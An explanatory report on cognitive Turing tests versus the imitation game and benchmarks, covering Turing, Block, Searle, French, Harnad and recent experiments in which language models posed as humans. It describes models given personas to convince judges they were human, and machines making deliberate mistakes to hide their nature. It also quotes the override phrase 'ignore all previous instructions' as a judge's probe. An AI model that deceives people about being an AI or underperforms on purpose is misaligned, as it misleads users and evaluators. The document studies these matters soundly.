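# Cognitive Turing Tests: How They Differ from the Imitation Game and from Capability Benchmarks

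## What the imitation game, benchmarks and cognitive tests each compare

A Turing-style test judges a machine by comparing it with people. It is named after the British mathematician Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 that a judge should hold typed conversations with a hidden person and a hidden machine and then say which is which. Turing called this the imitation game. Most testing of AI systems today uses capability benchmarks, in which developers run a system on a fixed set of tasks and count how many it gets right. A third approach comes from cognitive psychology. Researchers give people and machines the same tasks and compare how they reach their answers, including where they make mistakes, what they do after a mistake, and how long they search before settling on an answer. These tests are sometimes called "cognitive Turing tests".

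A laboratory could run the imitation game, a benchmark and a cognitive test on the same system and reach three different conclusions, all of which could be correct, because each test compares something different.

### What goes on record, and who decides

| | Imitation game | Capability benchmark | Cognitive Turing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes on record | A typed conversation and the judge's verdict | Answers or finished tasks | The course of behaviour: order of moves, kinds of error, changes after feedback |
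| Standard of comparison | A live person in the same game | An answer key, then other systems' scores | The same measurements on a sample of people |
| Who or what decides | A human judge | A scoring rule | A statistical comparison, often by a trained classifier |
| What a pass supports | Judges cannot tell the machine from a person in conversation | The system can do tasks of this kind | The system reaches its answers in a human-like way, as far as the measurements go |

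Most of the argument is about the bottom row of the table. Turing drew a stronger conclusion from a pass than the one given there. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he took success in the game to be sufficient for thinking but not necessary, so a machine that does badly may still think. Jones and Bergen (2026) draw a weaker conclusion in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They ran the game with recent language models, some of which passed, and they interpret a win as showing how well a hidden player fits the judge's idea of what people are like.

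Human performance plays little part in a benchmark comparison. According to the Open Encyclopedia, benchmarks differ in that they are quantitative, use a standard set of tasks and typically compare one machine with another. Developers may report a human score beside the machine's, but the machine's score does not depend on whether it fails the same items as people.

The sample of people, called the human reference, matters far more in a cognitive test because their behaviour defines what counts as human-like. In *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) used 97 people from a single online pool. They state that "human-like" in their results means similar to those people on the chosen measurements, not similar to a standard human mind.

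The term "cognitive Turing test" does not refer to a single procedure, and the related labels overlap. Harnad, in *Minds, Machines and Turing*, described a hierarchy of Turing tests that runs from "toy" fragments of human ability through typed conversation and robotic behaviour to a match in internal workings. Mueller, in *Is the Turing Test Still Relevant?*, proposed a "Cognitive Decathlon", a set of behavioural tests for systems with bodies. The embodied Turing test in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* need not involve people. For example, an artificial beaver passes if its dam-building is indistinguishable from a real beaver's. Rmus and colleagues call their version the Process Turing Test.

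Here, "cognitive Turing test" means any test of whether a system produces its behaviour by processes like those of people, whatever the test's title. This includes the Process Turing Test but excludes the beaver. A decathlon would count only to the extent that its scorers looked at how a contestant performs the events, not just how well.

### Same answers, different steps

Two systems have an output match when they give the same answers, or when their answers and scores are statistically similar. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn's term for this is weak equivalence: the same inputs lead to the same outputs, whatever happens in between. Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, takes from the philosopher Owen Flanagan an example of how little this settles. A computer receives the numbers 1 to 6 and returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126. One program that does this computes

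(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n.

Suppose a program computes (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n. For any whole number n from 1 to 5, one of the brackets is zero, so the program returns n. For 6, the product is 120 and the program returns 126. A second program computes the same product but adds (2n − n) instead of n. The two programs give the same answer for every input, so no list of answers can distinguish them, even though only the second doubles n and subtracts. A real test can distinguish even less, because it samples only some of the inputs. If it tried only 1 to 5, it could not distinguish either program from a third that just returns its input.

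These programs lack a closer relation that Pylyshyn calls strong equivalence. The textbook chapter *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* gives three conditions for it. The two systems must turn the same inputs into the same outputs, use the same algorithm (the same step-by-step procedure) to do so, and build that algorithm from the same basic operations. Buller gives a more formal version. For any system that can run both procedures, each intermediate state in the first must have exactly one counterpart in the second, and wherever the first leads from state A to state B, the second must lead from A's counterpart to B's. The two programs don't meet this condition because the doubling step has no counterpart in the simpler program.

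The vision scientist David Marr analysed information-processing systems at three levels: what a system computes, the steps it uses, and the material that carries them out. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) point out in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* that weak equivalence is agreement at the first level and strong equivalence is agreement at the second. The second level also includes the basic operations, because algorithms consist of them. Neither kind of equivalence requires the same material, so a silicon machine could in principle be strongly equivalent to a brain.

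Pylyshyn had a similar three-level scheme, which he illustrated with an old electromechanical calculator. To explain why its printing is faint, we have to describe its electricity and mechanics. To explain why it takes longer to find the logarithm of a large number than of a small one, when it adds large and small numbers equally fast, we have to describe its method. In *What is Cognitive Science?*, Pylyshyn suggests that it may be especially quick with the logarithm of 1 because that answer is stored in the machine. The questions about logarithms start only from outward behaviour, here timing, and lead to the steps inside the calculator.

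Psychologists reason about people in the same way. In the 1960s Saul Sternberg showed people lists of one to six digits, then a single digit, and asked whether it had been on the list. A person might check the remembered list until they reach the digit, or might check the whole list every time. Both methods give the same answers, but they predict different response times. If people stop when they find the digit, they check only half the list on average when it is there, so the time to answer "yes" should increase half as fast with list length as the time to answer "no". Sternberg's results fitted the second method, so people seem to check the whole list even after they have found the digit. Buller takes this as a warning against assuming that the human method is the efficient one.

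Mistakes are evidence of the same sort. The psychologist Alan Baddeley found that when people hold words in memory briefly, they confuse those that sound alike, even if they have only read them, which suggests that they store the words by sound. How much such evidence can show is disputed. Buller argues that timing can favour one program over its rivals only if each kind of state in the program corresponds to a kind of brain state, and many philosophers of mind deny that it does.

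Current tests of AI systems mostly look for a process match, which is a weaker standard than strong equivalence. Two systems have a process match when they show similar patterns in how they reach their answers, such as the same kinds of error, search and adjustment. The match is a matter of degree and depends on which patterns the researcher measures. Richardson and colleagues think that a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, is unlikely to run the brain's algorithm and doesn't need to. They would compare people and machines on seven features of problem-solving activity, including trial and revision. They call a process match "strong equivalence" and use "hard equivalence" for what Pylyshyn called strong equivalence. This report uses "strong equivalence" in Pylyshyn's sense.

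Many of the informative patterns appear only as a solver repeats what can be called the cognitive loop, in which it takes in its situation, draws on memory, chooses, acts and revises in light of the result. Someone looking for lost keys, for example, repeats this loop with each pocket they check. A single answer shows at most one pass through the loop, which is a good reason for cognitive tests to use tasks with many moves.

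### Seven digits

An invented example shows how the tests treat the same two performers. A person and a program each hear a hundred lists of seven digits and try to repeat them in order. Each repeats 60 lists correctly and makes exactly one mistake in each of the other 40. Of the person's 40 mistakes, 30 fall in the middle three places, and 24 are swaps of two neighbouring digits, such as repeating 4 8 2 9 1 7 3 as 4 8 9 2 1 7 3. The program makes only 2 such swaps, and its mistakes are spread evenly along the list, so about 17 fall in the middle three places.

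A benchmark would score both at 60 percent. That score is enough for many purposes, such as deciding how often to trust either of them with a phone number.

The result of the imitation game depends on what the judge asks. A judge who only makes small talk never tests memory for digits, and one who reads out a single list gets a flawless reply 60 percent of the time from either player. A judge who knows about swaps could learn more by reading out five lists. The person swaps neighbouring digits on 24 percent of lists, so the chance of at least one swap in five lists is 1 − 0.76⁵, or about 75 percent. The program swaps them on 2 percent of lists, so its chance is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 percent. That difference would be a useful clue, but five lists and five replies take ten messages, while the five-minute games that Jones and Bergen ran had a median length of eight messages, and their judges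 mostly made small talk.

A cognitive test would report a clear mismatch. Swaps make up 60 percent of the person's slips and 5 percent of the program's, and the middle of the list accounts for 75 percent against 43. Numbers like these, computed from the course of behaviour, are process features. Rmus and colleagues computed very similar ones from a real digit-recall task, one of thirty tasks that they gave to people and to AI agents. On 13 of the thirty the agents' scores were statistically level with people's. On those 13, a classifier working from scores alone could barely separate the two groups, with an average AUC of 0.55, while one working from process features reached 0.88. (The AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen human above a randomly chosen machine, so 0.5 is coin-tossing and 1 is perfect.)

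One person is a poor human reference. Someone else might remember the digits in chunks and make mistakes where one chunk meets the next, so a proper test would need enough people to show how much they vary.

Suppose the programmer sees the result and rewrites the program to store every list perfectly and then, on 24 lists in a hundred, swap two neighbouring digits near the middle before replying. With a little more tuning of the remaining slips, the program matches the person on both features. This is a process match on the two things measured, but it is nowhere near strong equivalence, because nobody remembers a phone number by storing it perfectly and then scrambling it. Further measurements might expose the trick. If people hold digits by sound, they should have more trouble with digits that sound alike, whereas the program would treat all digits the same unless the programmer patched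 that too.

### When the verdicts disagree

A program that recalled all hundred lists would get the top score on the benchmark. In the imitation game, it would reveal that it was a machine as soon as a judge gave it a list of forty digits, unless it pretended to forget some. A machine that refused on moral grounds to lie would also fail immediately, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* notes, because the judge could just ask whether it is a machine.

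Jones and Bergen's results show that success in the imitation game depends only loosely on a model's ability. When they told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who uses slang, judges picked it as the human in 73 percent of games. When they told the same model little more than to convince the judge that it was human, judges picked it in 36 percent. Judges' verdicts were also among the most accurate when they were based on a player's *not* knowing something, which benchmarks do not reward.

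A program that talks convincingly can also fail a benchmark. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, fits the user's sentences into templates and cannot solve algebra or chemistry problems. Judges in the same experiments still took it for the human in 23 percent of games, which is well short of a pass but about as often as they chose GPT-4o with the bare instruction (21 percent). Other simple programs have come closer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records that PC Therapist fooled half of its judges in 1991 and Eugene Goostman fooled a third in 2014. Both trials were very small, so they are poor evidence that either program could pass a properly run game, though they are better evidence that a program can sound human for a few minutes without being good at much else.

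Unlike the imitation game and benchmarks, cognitive tests count any departure from the human pattern as a mismatch, even when the program does better than people. In the imitation game, judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real people it played against 73 percent of the time, which counts as an especially good result. Perfect recall, however, would count against a program in a cognitive test on any task where people make mistakes. Richardson and colleagues accept that, under their own proposal, a solver that reaches a worse answer through a fuller process of trial and revision could outscore one that gets the answer right.

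## Turing's imitation game and the dispute over what passing shows

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) opens by asking whether machines can think, but replaces that question within a paragraph. Turing wrote that if the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think", we could look for it with an opinion poll, which he considered absurd. He instead asked a question about a game, which he thought was closely related to the original and much less ambiguous. Philosophers still disagree about how closely the two questions are related. Several of their objections amount to the complaint that the judge sees what a machine writes but not how the machine arrived at it. The same complaint also motivates cognitive Turing tests.

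### How the game works

The game begins with a man and a woman who sit apart from an interrogator. The interrogator knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is which by asking questions. The man tries to mislead the interrogator. He could describe a woman's haircut when asked about his hair, for example. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. Insisting that she is the woman would not work, since the man can write the same thing.

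Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in a 2004 commentary on Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, points out that the original game is part of the scoring, because it supplies the error rate that the machine has to equal. As a hypothetical example, if interrogators mixed up the man and the woman in 35 games out of 100, a machine that they mistook for the person in about 35 games out of 100 would do well, even though they would still be right most of the time.

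Some scholars read this literally, which means the machine pretends to be a woman. But eight pages later Turing restated the question with a man as the other player, and in 1952 he said the machine has to pretend to be a man. Copeland and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy both conclude that he wanted the machine to imitate a human being of either sex, which is the version most people know.

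The players communicate in writing, ideally by teleprinter (a typewriter that sends text down a wire), so that their voices and looks don't reveal who they are. Turing wanted to separate people's intellectual capacities from their physical ones, and he saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial skin. Written questions can still cover almost any subject. His own examples are a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a chess problem and a sum. The player asked to add 34957 and 70764 pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621.

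The correct answer is 105721. Turing does not comment on the slip, but later in the paper he explains that a machine built for the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because perfect accuracy would expose it. These mistakes would help the machine pass, but they also make the game a poor way to learn how a machine does sums. The machine could work out the right answer first and then change it, like the program that swapped digits on purpose.

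### The forecast, the jury and the contests

Turing also made a forecast, which people often mistake for the rules of the game. He believed that in about fifty years programmers could make computers with about 10⁹ binary digits of storage (about 125 megabytes) play so well that, after five minutes of questions, an average interrogator would identify the players correctly no more than 70 percent of the time. That is roughly 6,000 times the storage of the Manchester computer he was then using.

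Turing's forecast implies that interrogators would be wrong at least 30 percent of the time, and "fooling 30 percent of judges" has since become a popular pass mark. But the only standard Turing set in the paper is the comparison with the man and the woman. Shieber (2004), introducing an anthology on the test, uses a stricter standard, under which a machine passes if interrogators do no better than guessing. A machine that fooled a third of its judges would fulfil the forecast but fail Shieber's standard.

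In *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952), a BBC radio discussion, the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite questioned Turing about his test. Turing now described a jury instead of a single interrogator. The jurors should not be experts on machines, and the machine has to fool a considerable proportion of them. In a passage quoted in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007), Turing adds that each jury should judge many times and should sometimes face a real man. Otherwise the jurors could answer "It must be a machine" every time without thinking.

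This version has the jury judge one hidden player at a time, whereas the 1950 interrogator compares two. Turing also gave a more cautious forecast on the radio. According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, he thought it would take "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. That is compatible with his 1950 forecast, which covered only five minutes of questions and a 30 percent error rate.

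Contest organisers have since staged public versions of the game. The best known was the annual Loebner Prize, where, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, unsubtle questions easily exposed the programs entered up to 2000. The programmers were mostly trying to win the minor prize for the year's best entry. In 2014, the chatbot Eugene Goostman fooled a third of its judges at an event for the Royal Society in London while posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. An account on OpenMind, a website of the Spanish bank BBVA, calls this the first time a machine passed the test, while IEEE Spectrum denies that it passed. The claim that it passed depends on treating Turing's forecast as a pass mark. The boy's age and nationality also excused odd English and gaps in his knowledge, although Turing might not have minded, since he said on the radio that the machine could use "all sorts of tricks". Warwick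 and Shah, who organised the Royal Society tests, also used them to study the mistakes people make when telling machines from humans, which is probably the best use of such a small trial.

### What Turing thought a pass would show

Turing soon raised an objection to his own test, that a machine might fail to pass for a man while still doing something we ought to call thinking. A man who tried to pass for a machine would likewise fail at once, because he would be slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. Turing called the objection "a very strong one", but he answered that we need not worry about it if some machine can play the game well.

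That answer makes sense only if success counts in a machine's favour and failure leaves the question open. Copeland also concludes that Turing cannot have been defining thinking as success in the game, since Turing allowed that a thinking machine might fail. Copeland compares this with breathing, where breathing spontaneously is enough to show that a person is alive, but a person can be alive without doing so. Turing also said on the radio that he did not want to define thinking. Proudfoot recalls in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* that, if Turing had to define it, the best he could offer was a sort of buzzing inside his head.

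The evidence that Turing took success to be *sufficient* is a little less direct. He called the game a "criterion" for thinking, and he defended it against Jefferson, who had argued that a machine could not equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, taken to the extreme, this argument would mean we could never be sure that anyone else thinks. We avoid this problem in everyday life through "the polite convention that everyone thinks", and he wanted to treat machines no worse.

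Turing then imagined an oral examination on the sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would still call this "an easy contrivance" if the machine could keep it up. He noted that examiners use the same method to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". So Turing expected good questions to reveal something about whether the answers came from understanding, even though the examiner never sees the student's working.

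### Three readings of the test

Despite this, many writers have read the test as an operational definition, which defines a thing by the procedure for detecting it. On this reading, "thinking" just means passing the test, so any machine that passes is thinking. Copeland quotes Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges and the cognitive scientist Robert French as reading the test this way, but finds no support for the reading in Turing's texts. It is also the easiest reading to refute, because a single conceivable machine that passes without thinking would be enough.

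The philosopher James Moor defends the test as a source of inductive evidence. Passing gives us good but fallible grounds for believing that a machine thinks, and later discoveries could change our minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports his example of a machine that turns out to have passed because a person was operating it by remote control. The encyclopedia adds that success in a single short game against an inexperienced judge should raise our confidence only slightly, because an unintelligent machine might get lucky, but that luck becomes a poor explanation after many long games with skilled judges and skilled human players.

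Diane Proudfoot's reading starts from a 1948 report in which Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept". Whether we regard something as intelligent, he wrote, depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. He then described an early version of the game, in which a judge plays chess against a human opponent and against a "paper machine", a person with pencil and paper who follows written rules as a computer would. Turing had tried something like this, and reported that the judge might find it quite hard to tell the two apart.

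Proudfoot (2022), in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'*, infers that Turing took intelligence to depend on our responses, as some philosophers think colour does. On their view, roughly, a thing is red if it looks red to normal people in normal light. She proposes that, similarly, a computer thinks if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted imitation game. Like Copeland, she insists that this is only a sufficient condition.

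Proudfoot's reading explains some features of the game that are otherwise puzzling. Turing could have tested a machine's behaviour by giving it a set of tasks. Instead, he hid two players from an interrogator and counted the interrogator's mistakes, which makes more sense if the interrogator's response is what matters. Proudfoot considers whether the 1948 remark is a warning that our state of mind leads us into error, but rejects this because the machine succeeds in the game precisely when the interrogator does imagine intelligence. Her account fits less well with the oral examination, which Turing presents as a way to find out something about the student. She is probably right about why the game has this form, though Moor's reading is probably the better guide to what we can learn from a pass.

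Which reading is correct matters for cognitive Turing tests. If passing is evidence, as Moor thinks, further evidence about how the machine works can strengthen or overturn the verdict. If Proudfoot is right about the criterion, such evidence would matter only if it changed how the machine appears to an average interrogator in the game.

### Block's lookup table

A machine could hold a conversation by looking up every reply in a table. Its programmers would write in advance a sensible reply to everything a judge could type, at every point in a conversation of up to an hour. The machine would find the conversation so far in the table and print the reply stored there. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy described a machine of this kind in 1956, and the philosopher Ned Block made it famous in 1981. In Block's version, the replies are the ones his fictional Aunt Bertha would have given. The machine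 would pass any test of up to an hour, but Block thought it had "all of the intelligence of a toaster". Shieber compares it to the teleprinter in Turing's game, which also relays replies whose intelligence comes from somebody else.

Monkeys at typewriters might also pass a test by a fluke, but they would soon fail further tests. The Aunt Bertha machine would keep passing tests of the same length because it has a suitable reply for every possible question. Block concluded that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour, and that no test of behaviour alone can guarantee that a system is intelligent.

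The difficulty is the size of the table. Take a very short conversation in which the judge types only 100 words, and suppose that there are 1,000 possible words at each of the 100 places. The number of different strings is 1,000 multiplied by itself a hundred times:

1,000¹⁰⁰ = (10³)¹⁰⁰ = 10³⁰⁰.

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even if one atom could store a string and its reply, the table would need the atoms of 10²²⁰ universes.

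The table would still be too large if the machine gave the same baffled reply to every nonsensical string of words, even though most strings are nonsense. With only ten sensible choices for each word, there would still be 10¹⁰⁰ strings, which would take 10²⁰ universes. Longer conversations would need much larger tables. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Drew McDermott's calculation that a table for 50 exchanges would need about 10²²²⁷⁸ entries.

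Shieber uses the limits on storage to defend the test. He accepts that Block's machine is possible in principle, but argues that no machine of physically realistic size could pass by memorising conversations. He borrows the interactive proof from theoretical computer science. In such a proof, a questioner becomes convinced of a claim by asking questions that the other party could not keep answering correctly if the claim were false. There is always some chance of error, but the questioner can make it as small as they like by asking more questions.

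The same reasoning works for conversation. A table with 10⁸⁰ entries would cover only one in 10²²⁰ of the strings in the example above, so if the judge could type any of them, the machine would almost certainly have no reply stored. If a machine keeps answering sensibly, we can therefore be practically certain that it is working out at least some of its replies. Shieber mentions a version of the test by David Dowe and Alan Hájek that limits the size of the program and its data relative to how well the machine performs.

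Shieber's defence depends on judges being hard to predict. Real judges often make small talk, and a program with a modest stock of replies can handle much of it. Passing with such judges therefore rules out much less than the arithmetic implies.

Turing may have had a similar answer in mind. In a radio exchange that Copeland prints, Newman applies the phrase "thousands of millions of years" to a computer that works through every possible game of chess, and Turing agrees that the time such things take is the real technical difficulty. Copeland says only that this is perhaps a hint of how Turing would have replied to the lookup table. That seems fairer than IEEE Spectrum's account, which says the two men made it clear that a search through stored conversations could take that long. Copeland himself replies that the objection describes a world very unlike ours, and that Turing needed his claim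 to be true only in the actual world.

Block's argument still shows that passing does not *logically* guarantee intelligence, because there is no contradiction in the idea of a machine that converses perfectly just by looking up its replies. Storage limits rule out the complete table, but not programs that would fit on real computers. The Stanford Encyclopedia likewise warns that there may be other, physically possible ways to produce a mere simulation of intelligence. Shieber also says that he has answered Block without showing that the test is sufficient.

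### Searle's Chinese room

In his 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, John Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, which he cannot read. He matches the shapes of the characters to those in the rulebook, copies out the characters it specifies, and passes them back. The rules are so good that his answers read like those of a native speaker. He understands no Chinese, although he is doing everything a computer running the same program would do. Searle concludes that running a program, however sophisticated, is never enough for understanding, even if the program does well in the imitation game.

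If this argument works, it also counts against cognitive Turing tests, because the room could be strongly equivalent to a Chinese speaker even though Searle is still manipulating symbols he doesn't understand.

The best-known answer is the systems reply. It holds that if anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system, which includes the rulebook, the notes Searle makes as he works, and Searle himself. On this view, the claim that the program produces understanding is about the whole system, so Searle doesn't need to understand Chinese for it to be true, just as a single neuron doesn't need to understand Chinese for a person to.

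Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system and still not understand a word of Chinese. Defenders of the systems reply say that his head would now contain two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese, and that the first could fail to understand Chinese even if the second did. This sounds strange, but the scenario is already strange, because it requires a man to memorise a program for fluent Chinese. The systems reply shows that Searle's own failure to understand Chinese is not enough to prove his conclusion, but it doesn't establish that the system understands anything. People who are sure either way are mostly relying on intuition.

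Shieber describes two intuitions about intelligence. Some philosophers think of it as like a cold. A child can cough and stay in bed to get out of school without having the germ, and a machine could likewise show all the signs of intelligence without what normally causes them. Others think of it as like fluency in Italian. If someone has just talked to you for an hour in perfect Italian, it would be silly to suggest they are only pretending to be fluent.

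### French's questions about human experience

While Block and Searle thought the game was too easy, Robert French argued in 1990 that it was too hard. He thought a judge could always expose a machine by asking what he called subcognitive questions, which depend on associations that people build up over a lifetime without noticing. In his view, a machine would need to have experienced the world as people do to answer these questions like a person.

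One of French's proposals uses word recognition. People recognise a string of letters as a word slightly faster if they have just seen a related word, so a judge who knew the usual times could look for this pattern in the players' answers. Another uses invented words. French expected English speakers to agree that "Flugblogs" is a bad name for a breakfast cereal and that "Flugly" is a good name for a child's teddy bear. A third asks the players to rate how well things fit unlikely categories. According to French, people would rate a pen higher as a weapon than a grand piano as a wheelbarrow. Nobody teaches us these answers, and it would be very hard to write down all the experience they draw on.

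The Stanford Encyclopedia gives several replies to French. Turing chose written messages to screen out irrelevant clues, so the organisers could also hide response times if these gave machines away. Few judges would think of asking French's questions. People may also agree less on the answers than he supposed. For example, one of the encyclopedia's authors thinks "Flugly" would be a terrible name for a teddy bear, because it sounds like "fugly", a slang word from that author's student days. And a machine that learns might pick up the same associations as a child.

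That last reply has become more important since French wrote. Language models learn from enormous quantities of human writing, which reflects many of our associations, so a model may be able to give typical human ratings without ever having seen a teddy bear. French's questions would then show only that a player had learned enough from what people write about their lives, which it could do without having lived one.

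French thought his questions made the game "virtually useless" as a test of intelligence, because a machine could be intelligent without sharing our associations. Turing had already accepted that a thinking machine might fail. For a cognitive Turing test, sensitivity to differences in association is an advantage. The word-recognition question is a small cognitive test that a judge could include in a conversation to check for the pattern in how quickly people answer, as well as what they say.

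### Harnad's ladder

Stevan Harnad responded to worries about the game by proposing stronger versions of it. In his numbered hierarchy, which Shieber summarises, the imitation game is T2 and compares only words. T3 adds everything a person can do with a body, so the machine would have to be a robot that sees, hears and handles things as we do. T4 also requires the machine's internal functions to be indistinguishable from ours down to a fine scale, and T5 requires the machine to be indistinguishable from us at every level.

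Harnad favours T3, which he calls the Total Turing Test. He considered requiring a match down to the molecules of the nervous system, but decided against it because he thought no problems about modelling the mind would remain once we knew how to build a robot that passed T3. Someone who accepts Block's argument will disagree, because a robot could also run on a lookup table, though an even more absurdly large one, with a stored movement for everything it might see or touch.

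The Stanford Encyclopedia raises a different difficulty, which is that T3 may be unnecessary. Harnad suspected that a machine would need a robot's full abilities to converse as well as people do. If so, any machine that passed T2 could also pass T3. Recent language models cast doubt on this suspicion, because some have passed T2 in short conversations without having bodies. This strengthens the case for T3 as a separate test, although a machine without a body might still fail under hours of determined questioning.

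Cognitive Turing tests do not fit neatly into Harnad's hierarchy. Most use only behaviour, as T2 and T3 do, but they use it to learn about the inner steps that he leaves for T4. They can also require much less than T4, since two systems could go through the same steps with very different parts.

### Rapaport on language models

In *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026), William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, extends the dispute to current language models. He doubts that it makes sense to ask whether they have passed "the" Turing test, since there are many versions. He would rather ask whether a system has consistently passed many versions with many judges, and he thinks the answer depends heavily on the judge.

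A credulous judge, in Rapaport's terms, is an ordinary person who chats with a system and either cannot tell it from a human or isn't interested in trying. An incredulous judge is an expert who probes for abilities that a thinking being ought to have. Language models do well with credulous judges. Rapaport counts anyone who accepts an AI-written answer at the top of a Google search as a credulous judge, even if they don't realise they are judging anything. Language models have mostly failed to convince incredulous judges. Turing asked for average interrogators and jurors who were not experts on machines. This seems to favour the machine, but Rapaport notes that someone who knows little about computers can still have demanding views about intelligence.

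He wants experts to look for abilities such as planning, acting without a prompt, remembering earlier conversations, revising beliefs and caring about the truth. He thinks that language models lack many of these, but warns that their abilities advance so fast that his list may already be out of date. Some of it is, since AI agents now plan and carry out long software tasks with little human help. Other items, such as whether a model cares about the truth, are much harder to settle by looking at what it can do.

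Rapaport separates whether a system passes from whether it passes in the right way, for example by human-like cognition. He thinks the way it passes is irrelevant to the judge's verdict. We decide that other people are intelligent from what they say and do, without checking how their neurons fire, and he sees no reason to treat machines differently. He does not deny that internal processing matters to cognitive science, but he thinks it matters to the judge only when the output falls short.

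The comparison with other people is weaker than it looks, because we have good reason to believe that our friends' brains work much as ours do, even though we do not check their neurons. When they talk sensibly, we can fairly assume that they get there in a familiar way. That assumption is in doubt for a language model. Rapaport's position works best for deciding whether to *call* a system intelligent, but it does not help someone who wants to know whether the system solves problems as people do.

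An examiner can ask the system to explain its answers, as Turing's examiner did with the sonnet, but the explanation may not give the real reason for them. Rapaport describes how the computer scientist Lance Fortnow asked ChatGPT why it had used female pronouns in a translation about the mathematician Vera T. Sós. It answered that Vera is a woman's name. That reason is sensible and may be correct, but Rapaport asked how Fortnow could know that it was a real explanation and not more text of the kind that usually follows such a question. Fortnow conceded that there was some circularity and that he could hope for, at best, an overly simplified view of the model's reasoning.

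People have the same problem to some extent. Rapaport mentions that split-brain patients, whose hemispheres have been largely disconnected by surgery, sometimes invent plausible reasons for actions they cannot explain. He suggests that many of our explanations may be no better. If he is right, an oral examination can show that a player can give good reasons, but not that those reasons led to the answer.

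## How language models have done in the imitation game

The dispute over what a pass would show was hypothetical until recently, because no machine had passed a controlled version of the three-player game. In March 2025, Jones and Bergen released results in which two language models passed. The full study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026, by which time a third model had also passed.

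### The San Diego experiments

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the hidden human player. The judge saw two chat windows side by side, one connected to a person and one to a machine, and had up to five minutes to question both before picking the human. The software delayed the machine's messages according to their length, so that fast replies would not give it away. The analysis covers 1,023 games.

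The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 and the chatbot ELIZA. The language models received one of two prompts, or written instructions given before a conversation. The bare prompt contained instructions to convince the judge that the model was human, along with the rules, some recent news and facts known to the human players, such as which psychology courses were on offer. The persona prompt added the shy, slang-using character, who also knows internet culture. Jones and Bergen chose this character after trying five prompts on seven models, so the persona prompt is closer to the best they could find than to a typical one.

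The table gives each machine's win rate, which is the share of games in which the judge picked it as the human.

| Machine and prompt | Undergraduates | Prolific | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, bare | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, bare | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, bare | 17% | 25% | 21% |

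ELIZA was included to check the judges. If they had chosen at random, ELIZA would have won about half its games, and a language model's 50 percent win rate would not have been evidence of successful imitation. ELIZA's low win rate shows that most judges were paying enough attention to catch a weak imitation.

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 15-minute games and 205 new people from Prolific. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. With the persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59 percent of its games and Llama 3.1 won 56 percent, while ELIZA's win rate fell to 17 percent. Llama gives the fairest comparison between the two lengths because the model, the type of prompt and the source of judges stayed the same. Its win rate fell from 65 percent to 56 percent, so longer conversations may help judges a little, though a drop of that size could be chance.

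### What the judges asked

Judges made small talk in 61 percent of the five-minute games and asked about feelings, opinions, humour or experiences in 50 percent (a game could count under both). In 19 percent they asked whether the player was human. Only 12 percent of games included the questions about knowledge and reasoning that Turing had imagined.

Their reasons were similar. The most common were about style, such as a typo or a natural turn of phrase, followed by how smoothly the conversation went. Many judges could offer only a gut feeling. Some judged ELIZA to be human because it was unhelpful, and one wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude". These judges were comparing each player with their idea of an AI system as well as their idea of a person, and ELIZA does not resemble the polite, knowledgeable assistant that people now expect.

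The most accurate judges typed nonsense or tried to make the player abandon its instructions, with messages like "ignore all previous instructions". Few judges did either, and Jones and Bergen caution that those who did may have been more skilful in other ways. Questions about human experience were among the least useful. Models learn from a lot of writing about being in love or feeling the wind, so they can answer these easily.

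### What a win rate of 73 percent means

If a machine's conversation were indistinguishable from a person's, judges would pick the machine as the human half the time. They picked GPT-4.5 with the persona in 185 of 254 games. Random guessing would produce about 127 such picks, with a standard deviation of about 8, so chance does not explain the result.

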